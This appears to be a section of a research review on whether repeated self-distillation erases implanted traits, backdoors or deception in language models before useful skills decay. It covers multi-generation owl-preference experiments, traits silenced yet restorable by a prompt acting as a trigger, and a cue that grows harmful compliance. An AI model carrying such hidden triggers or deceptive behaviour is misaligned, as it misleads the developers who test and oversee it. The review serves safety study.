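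### Ten generations of owls

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the number-sequence experiments on subliminal learning to ten generations and examined the models' internals as well as their answers. The first teacher was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that the researchers had fine-tuned on 90 examples to prefer owls. It continued 30,000 lists of numbers, and a filter removed any answer that contained words. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining answers, then wrote numbers for the next fresh copy. No later model trained on text about owls.

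The researchers ran three such chains and asked each model 20 questions that called for a choice of animal. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Across the three chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model did not mention owls in any of its 300 answers.

Most of the loss in owl preference came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. The decline then slowed. Each student's owl rate averaged 86% of its predecessor's between the first and fifth generations, and 93% between the fifth and tenth. Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would disappear or settle at a low level.

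Vo and colleagues measured the trait internally by finding the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted the teachers' activations from the original model's, then measuring how far each student had moved in that direction. To avoid circularity, they compared each chain's students with the teachers from the other two chains. In one of the later layers, students had on average about 75% of the teacher's shift in the first generation and 58% in the tenth. A simple curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted the next three almost exactly. If the curve held, students would keep about 45% of the shift after a hundred generations.

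These figures come from conditions that favoured transfer, because the researchers chose two of the three chains for their teachers' many usable number lists. Eight teachers trained in the same way all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a further chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so its first student had few examples to learn from. That student did not pick up the trait, and the internal shift was zero. This again fits the prediction that a trait needs enough data to survive, although the teachers also differed in other ways. The study tracked only the preference for owls, so it can't show whether useful abilities lasted longer.

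### Silenced and removed traits

A trait is *silenced* if a model no longer shows it under the conditions tested but keeps an internal change that can bring it back. It is *removed* if bringing it back is no easier than producing it in a model that never had it. Behavioural tests alone can't distinguish the two.

Vo and colleagues found a clear example when they changed the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. All the students had trained with Qwen's default prompt. When the researchers left the prompt blank, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their activations still shifted in the owl direction on every question, by 26% to 29% as much as the teachers' did. The first teachers still named owls in 75% to 87% of answers without the default prompt. The students' preference had therefore come to depend much more on that prompt,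 which now worked like a trigger although nobody had designed it as one.

A trait can lose its effect on answers long before it disappears internally because probabilities don't change in proportion to activations. In an invented example, the original model gives owls log-odds of −8, or a probability of 0.03%, and the teacher's internal shift adds 12, so the teacher names owls 98% of the time. A student with 60% of the shift has log-odds of −0.8 and names owls 31% of the time. A student with 27% of the shift has log-odds of about −4.8 and names them less than 1% of the time.

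The main evaluation used top-p sampling at 0.8, which can hide a remaining trait because it prevents an unlikely animal from appearing at all. To check whether a trait is gone, experimenters should therefore measure the probability of the implanted answer directly, as well as count sampled answers.

The researchers also tested whether the trait could return, since an internal measurement doesn't prove that it could. They calculated the average difference between a tenth-generation student's activations and the original model's, scaled it up, and added it to the original model's activations while it wrote. With the default prompt left blank, the original model named owls in 18.9% of its answers at the strongest setting, although the students themselves had never named them. Differences from the failed chain, and from a control chain whose first model had no preference, never made it name owls.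 The student's internal change was therefore enough, when amplified, to bring out the behaviour.

Vo and colleagues measured the difference under the default prompt, where the students still sometimes named owls. They showed that a trait can be expressed in one context but not in another. They did not show that many generations suppress it in every context. They also knew which trait to look for, and their internal test of the students required the teachers. A simpler test, built from the original model's representation of an owl, had become unreliable by the tenth generation in two of the three chains.

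Internal changes can also be a poor guide to behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, internal drift fluctuated throughout the experiments and did not reliably track changes in alignment. That drift measure was general, whereas the owl direction came from models with the trait, but neither can replace a relearning test.

A silent trait, one the teacher never shows, matters most if each student continues from its teacher's weights, because the trait can then persist even when the training data contains no trace of it. If each student starts from a clean model, the trait can pass on only through the data, and nobody has tested whether a silent trait does so over repeated rounds of distillation.

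### Patterns that survive without an implant

The theory also makes predictions about ordinary language, where researchers can compare many patterns at once. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten generations with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, without an implanted trait or trigger. In each generation, the latest model wrote continuations of 50,000 passages, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those continuations.

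Rare grammatical constructions lost the most variety. The researchers sorted 50 constructions by frequency and measured how varied their use remained. After ten generations, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted about nine.

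Some of this loss may have come from sampling at a temperature of 0.8 with top-p truncation at 0.95, which removed unlikely words in every generation. Irregular verbs provide better evidence of the learner's own biases. By the third generation, regular forms such as "wringed" were replacing rare irregular ones such as "wrung", while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Truncation alone is unlikely to have favoured "wringed", which is rare in human writing. The change suggests that models fell back on a general rule once they saw too few examples of the exception.

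A backdoor resembles an irregular verb because the model has to remember an exception to its generally good behaviour. If the trigger rarely appears, the exception should be among the first patterns to disappear. But the same pressure could preserve the implanted behaviour if the trigger appears often, or if the behaviour is itself a general rule, as emergent misalignment may be. The analogy is suggestive at best, because the study tested no harmful behaviour.

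Guo and colleagues measured how well models combined familiar words and structures in new ways. Accuracy on this test rose from 34% to 39% over three generations, then fell to 21% by the tenth. With fewer training passages, a related measure of structure peaked after one or two generations instead of three. Keeping only the passages that another model judged most informative and coherent left final accuracy at 41%, while discarding passages at random didn't preserve that structure. A few generations may therefore strengthen general structure before further ones damage it, as repeated fitting first improved the noisy sine curve and then flattened it.

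### Biases that grow from one generation to the next

If chains move towards what the learner already favours, a bias that comes from pretraining should hold steady or grow even where an added trait would fade. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this kind of bias in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on human-written biographies, then for five generations on biographies it had partly written itself. The bias was the model's tendency to recognise some occupations more readily in men and others in women. Nobody had implanted it, and it had no trigger.

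In the study, unequal treatment rose more and exam scores fell more when each student continued from its predecessor's weights than when it restarted from an earlier model. When each synthetic biography began with 30 tokens of a real one, the measure of unequal treatment rose from 13.2 to 19.4 with continued weights and to 17.9 with restarts. Scores on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 42.1% to 32.1% with continued weights and to 39.1% with restarts.

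The growth was uneven. With restarts, almost all of it came in the first generation, and the bias score then fluctuated. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples and kept its weights, the score rose to 18.8 by the second generation but was back at 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model scored 24.6% on MMLU, about the level of guessing, so its bias may have shrunk because it could no longer do the task well. A developer who saw only the bias score might mistake the drop for successful erasure.

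Wang (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found a similar trend in political bias. GPT-2, an early language model, leaned further to the right over successive generations of training on its own text. The bias kept growing even when the researchers limited the general decline in quality, and the two changes seemed to involve different groups of neurons. A method that keeps a chain's writing fluent may therefore not stop its biases from growing.

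Repeated self-distillation can also produce harmful behaviour that the first model did not show. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added a harmless cue that made safe models more compliant with harmful requests over successive rounds. They could produce this effect even with harmless training prompts that they found using the model's gradients. Like preference training, the cue gave every round a push that plain copying lacks. A developer who adds something to self-distillation to remove a known deception would therefore also need to test each generation for misbehaviour that the original model never had.

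## Whether the behaviour goes before useful abilities do

In kernel regression, self-distillation with a complexity penalty and no real labels eventually erases everything the model has learned, including any implanted behaviour. The 2023 proposal therefore works only if the implant fades much sooner than the useful abilities, so that a developer can stop in between.

### How many rounds the theorem guarantees

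Mobahi and colleagues proved that the fitted function can't collapse to zero for at least

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\lVert y\rVert}{\sqrt{K\varepsilon}} - 1\right)$$

rounds. Here *K* is the number of training examples, *ε* is the tolerated mean squared error, and ‖*y*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared labels. The last quantity, *κ*, is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

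The dependence on *κ* is awkward for the proposal. Self-distillation can be very selective only if the eigenvalues differ a lot, but large differences also reduce the number of guaranteed rounds. Theorem 5 gives a minimum for how far two components separate over those rounds. As the tolerance approaches zero, the guaranteed ratio between their remaining shares rises towards

$$\exp\left[\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{d_{\min}}{d_{\text{weak}}} - \frac{d_{\min}}{d_{\text{strong}}}\right)\right]$$

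This is largest for the strongest and weakest components, where the exponent becomes (1/*κ*)(1 − 1/*κ*). That expression peaks at 1/4, when the largest eigenvalue is twice the smallest. So within the guaranteed rounds, Theorem 5 never certifies a ratio above *e*<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 1.28. For the eigenvalues in the three-component example, where *κ* is 100, it certifies none above 1.01.

These figures are lower bounds, and the separation in real chains can be much larger. The proof counts the rounds by assuming the highest penalty that the eigenvalues allow and shrinking all the labels as fast as the weakest component would shrink, but it bounds the separation by assuming the lowest penalty. Both assumptions can't hold for the same labels unless all the eigenvalues are equal. For example, if two components have eigenvalues 2 and 1 and the tolerance is very strict, the weaker one is down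 to about 1% of its original size by the time the stronger one has shrunk to 10%, a ratio of ten.

### The three components at a fixed tolerance

The earlier calculation with eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1 kept the penalty at 0.1 in every round. In the original theorem, the tolerance stays fixed and the penalty changes. Each round's penalty *c* is the solution of

$$\sum_k \left(\frac{c}{c+d_k}\,z_k\right)^2 = K\varepsilon$$

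where *z<sub>k</sub>* is the size of component *k* in that round's labels. The left side adds up the squares of what the fit leaves out. If all three components start at size 1 and *Kε* is 0.258, the first penalty is again 0.1.

| Stage | Penalty | Core | Specialised | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 0.1 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| Round 1 | 0.47 | 95% | 62% | 9% |
| Round 2 | 2.8 | 74% | 16% | 0.3% |
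| Round 3 | 19 | 25% | 0.8% | about 0% |
| Round 4 | collapse | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The narrow component, which is the possible implant, goes first. But with the rising penalty, no round leaves it negligible and the specialised component mostly intact. After one round, 9% of the narrow component remains, and the next round removes nearly all of that along with three quarters of what was left of the specialised component. With the penalty held at 0.1, four rounds left 3% of the narrow component, 62% of the specialised component and 95% of the core. The rising penalty therefore makes the process faster but less selective.

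A stricter tolerance would help preserve useful abilities. As the tolerance approaches zero, the specialised component still has about 56% of its strength, and the core 94%, when the narrow component reaches 0.3%. But the chain would be much longer, because each round would change very little.

The example also shows how loose the guarantee is. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.024 rounds before the collapse, but the chain completes three. Theorem 5 therefore guarantees nothing about these components at this tolerance, although they separate by a factor of hundreds. To predict the outcome, a developer would have to know the eigenvalues and calculate it.

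### Rising and falling accuracy in image classifiers

Mobahi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in neural networks. They trained ResNet and VGG image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ran each chain from ten random starting points. The chains ran for more than ten rounds, whereas earlier studies had stopped after one or two. Accuracy on the training images, measured against the original labels, fell over the rounds. Accuracy on test images rose at first and then declined.

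The early gains suggest that the first rounds removed something harmful to prediction, and the later losses suggest that further rounds removed something useful, which matches the theory. But these classifiers had no implanted behaviour, and average accuracy over all test images doesn't show which patterns disappeared. A classifier could reach its best average accuracy after losing most of its ability to recognise an unusual kind of cat.

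The gains of the born-again networks levelled off instead, perhaps because their students also trained on the real labels.

### Real labels prevent collapse and preserve what they contain

The result by Borup and Andersen that real labels prevent a collapse follows from what happens to one component in one round. If the real labels have weight *α* and a share *b* of the component remains before the round, the share afterwards is

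$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{d}{c+d}\,\big[(1-\alpha)\,b + \alpha\big]$$

The *α* inside the bracket puts some of the original pattern back every time. The process settles where the new share equals the old one, and solving for that point gives

$$b = \frac{d}{d + c/\alpha}$$

With *c* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.2, the core settles at 95%, the specialised component at 67% and the narrow one at 17%. One ordinary fit with a penalty of 0.5 gives the same values.

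The chain therefore loses the main advantage of repeated fitting, because its end point is no more selective than that single heavier fit. In this example, the specialised component is 1.8 times as strong as the narrow one after the first training and 4.2 times as strong after five rounds. The ratio then falls back towards 4.0. By then, the narrow component has almost stopped shrinking, and further rounds mainly weaken the specialised skill. Borup and Andersen proved that, in general, the separation need not keep growing once real labels are mixed in.

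The end point also doesn't depend on where the chain starts, so poisoned labels would restore an implant that earlier rounds had completely erased. With the same settings, the narrow component would rise from zero to 10% after one round and 14% after two, and then approach 17% again. A developer who inherits a dataset along with a suspect model would need to be sure the dataset is clean before using it to stabilise the chain.

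Borup and Andersen ran chains of five steps with a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10. They compared ten fixed weights between 0 and 0.9 with a weight estimated afresh at each step. The estimated weights performed about as well as the best fixed weight and required much less computing than searching for it.

### When extra rounds keep helping

Over-regularisation isn't inevitable if the developer can tune every round. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, studied linear regression with a separate weight *ξ* for each round. The student's labels are

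$$\xi \times \text{teacher's prediction} + (1-\xi) \times \text{real label}$$

and *ξ* can be any number, including a negative one. The developer can always choose the weights so that an additional round changes nothing, which means the lowest achievable error never rises with the number of rounds. The number of rounds needed to reach the minimum is at most *r*, the number of independent directions in the inputs, as long as the inputs vary by a different amount in each direction.

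The potential gain is large. For a favourable family of problems, Pareek and colleagues proved that *r* rounds bring the excess error down to at most *γ*²/*n*, where *r* is also the number of directions, *γ*² is the variance of the noise and *n* is the number of examples. Ordinary regularised regression can't get below 0.98*rγ*²/*n*, so with 100 directions, repeated self-distillation has at most about one ninety-eighth of its excess error. The proven advantage over a single tuned round is much weaker. The lower bound on a single round's excess error is 0.99*rγ*²/(512*n*), so the theorem shows a gain from the later rounds only if there are more than about 517 directions.

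The favourable problems are also unusual in that all of the useful signal lies in the leading component. The other components contain only noise, so the developer can suppress them without losing anything useful. The proof works equally well if the signal lies in any other single component. If the signal is spread equally over all the components, no number of rounds beats ordinary regression. Language, arithmetic and programming are unlikely to share one component of a language model, so the largest gain probably doesn't carry over to language models.

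Results on real datasets varied accordingly. On air-quality measurements, two rounds of self-distillation cut the test error by 47%, from 2.01 to 1.06, while one round cut it only to 1.99. On data on household appliances' energy use, self-distillation brought no improvement.

The weights that produced the 47% gain were −0.9 and −16.2. With a weight of −16.2, each student label is 17.2 times the real label minus 16.2 times the teacher's prediction. This exaggerates whatever the teacher failed to learn, which is roughly the opposite of the 2023 proposal. In the three-component example, one round with a weight of −0.9 would raise the narrow component from 50% to about 73%, assuming the real labels contained it.

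Finding good weights is fairly easy in regression. The error is a quadratic function of the weight, so for one round a developer can try −1, 0 and 1, fit a parabola to the three results and take its lowest point. But a dormant backdoor hardly affects prediction error, so the weights that minimise that error could strengthen the backdoor, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

### Lost reasoning in language models

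Language models can lose abilities in ways that these regression results don't cover. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher's prompt contained the correct solution. The method had worked well in chemistry but reduced performance in mathematics by up to 40%.

The researchers traced much of the loss to a drop in the use of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". On 100 difficult problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote answers of about 13,000 tokens and used such words 182 times per answer. When its prompt included the full solution, its answers shrank to about 1,900 tokens, with nine of these words. A teacher model given the solution can answer without expressing doubt or backtracking. Its student learns the same confident style but has to solve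 problems without being given the solution.

To isolate the effect, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two sets of its own correct answers, with 800 in each set. The model had written one set without help and the other with the solution in its prompt. The table shows the scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original model | After training on unaided answers | After training on solution-guided answers |
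|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

The unaided answers match the 2023 proposal most closely, although only correct ones were kept, a selection step that plain self-distillation lacks. Training on them changed the scores by no more than about four points. This fits the calculation that a model learns very little, on average, from unaltered samples of its own text. One round of such training therefore seems fairly harmless to mathematical ability, and the severe damage came from the extra information in the teacher's prompt.

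In most of the experiments, the original model remained the teacher. When the teacher's weights instead slowly followed the student's, answers became even shorter and performance fell further, probably because a more confident student produced a more confident teacher, which made the student more confident in turn. This is the closest the study comes to several rounds of self-distillation, and it suggests that even modest changes in style can accumulate.

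The researchers also penalised ten of the hedging words during ordinary reinforcement learning, without self-distillation. Answers again became shorter and less accurate, though the drop was smaller. So the loss of these words appears to be a cause of the decline.

A developer could easily miss this kind of loss. The chemistry dataset had 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions were of the same types. The mathematics dataset had 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests used other kinds of problems. When Kim and colleagues trained on no more than 128 mathematics problems, training scores rose quickly while answers became up to eight times shorter. Performance on unfamiliar problems fell, and it fell further when there were fewer training problems.

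A developer trying to remove deception might also give the teacher a helpful prompt, such as an instruction to be honest, and this could change the model's reasoning in ways the developer did not intend. In the mathematics experiments, the model lost its habit of expressing doubt, a habit that an honest model needs.

### Which rare outputs disappear first

A chain that learns from sampled text can also lose outputs by chance. Suppose each student sees 1,000 answers from its teacher and reproduces their frequencies exactly. An answer with a share of 1% will almost certainly survive the first generation. Its share then drifts at random until it reaches either zero (a 99% chance) or 100% (a 1% chance), which takes a little over a hundred generations on average.

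This calculation is the same for a lie and for a sentence in a little-used language. It depends on how often the model produces the output and on the size of the sample, not on the output's complexity. Deceptive answers will probably disappear first if they are rarer than every useful kind of answer, but a valuable skill that is rarer still will probably disappear before they do.

Researchers call the general process model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that language models that train only on their predecessors' text also end up producing a single outcome. Long before that, common patterns become more common, rare and complex ones fade, and performance on rarely mentioned people, places and things declines. The speed depends on the amount of data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that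 models of simple distributions forget slowly when each generation has many samples.

Much of the early debate was about whether collapse would happen in practice. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models gradually lose information about real data when each generation trains on the previous one's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that year that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) distinguished training on purely synthetic data from training on a mixture of synthetic and real data.

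Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that some critics regard the most dramatic results as artefacts of experiments in which each new dataset replaces the last. This is a reasonable objection to forecasts about models trained on the web, where older human writing remains available, but it offers little reassurance about iterated self-distillation, which deliberately replaces the labels in every round. Accumulating the data would slow the loss of abilities, but it would also permanently keep answers from the first teacher, which has the implanted deception, in the training set. To avoid this, the developer would have to accumulate clean real data and leave those answers out.

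Theoretical work since then has mostly confirmed that the chain needs outside input to avoid collapse. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves, for a simplified model, that collapse is unavoidable without outside intervention. Mixing in real data helps, but gradually reducing its share fails to prevent collapse in the long run. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* offers a possible exception, in which models avoid collapse without any real data by discarding their own low-confidence outputs. But a backdoored model may be extremely confident in its triggered answer, so this filter could preserve the backdoor.

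Experiments on language models give some idea of the order in which abilities go. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that the rarest grammatical constructions lost the most variety in their ten-generation chains. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* that factual accuracy deteriorates while the text remains fluent, producing confident but wrong answers. How soon this happens depends heavily on the format of the instructions. This loss of accuracy complicates any test for deception, because a model that has forgotten a fact may give the same false answer as one that is hiding it. A developer would need to check which facts the model retains before treating a change in its false answers as a change in its honesty.

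Jarvis and colleagues argue that languages and dialects with little training data are especially vulnerable because they already lie in the tail of the distribution. They base this on earlier research and ran no new experiment, but the claim is plausible given what happened to rare constructions.

Restarting each student from the same base model slows the decline but may not stop it. *SIGMA* (2026) followed such a chain for 50 generations, using 1,000 short passages of technical text. A measure of how widely the outputs were spread fell slightly but consistently. No weight changes carried over between generations, so the narrowing data were enough to cause the fall.

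The share of rare outputs can be misleading. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on real pictures of clothing and accessories mixed with pictures made by the previous generation. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had added random noise to the generated images before retraining, which made some other items look like bags and made the actual bags less typical.

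A similar error is possible with language models. A developer who counts answers in Welsh might find as many as before, even though fewer of them are in good Welsh. A loose test for deception could likewise count confused answers as deceptive after the original lie has gone. Both tests need to measure the specific behaviour, not just anything in the same broad category.

The evidence is still patchy. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues point out in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* that studies of collapse in language models are hard to compare because they use different measures and cover different abilities. None of the collapse experiments described here included an implanted behaviour, so they show which useful patterns are fragile but not whether deception is more fragile. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats collapse as a way to make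 language models forget, but unlearning requires knowing what the model should forget.

For a known implant, an experimenter may be able to predict whether it will disappear before useful abilities do without running many rounds of distillation. Zhang and colleagues trained many separate students for a single generation on datasets with different numbers of rare examples. They measured what each student produced, then combined the results to estimate the risk that the typical rare examples would fall below half their original share after six rounds. For nine of ten simple generators, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, it was 16.4 points, because that generator's response changed from round to round.

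The same approach could compare an implanted deception with a harmless skill. The experimenter would train students for one generation on text containing different numbers of examples of each, measure how often the students reproduced them, and chain the results to predict how often each would appear after many generations. The predictions would be most reliable if every student started from the same clean model. If each student started from its teacher's weights, later students would probably respond differently to the same data, and the experimenter would have to run the full chain.
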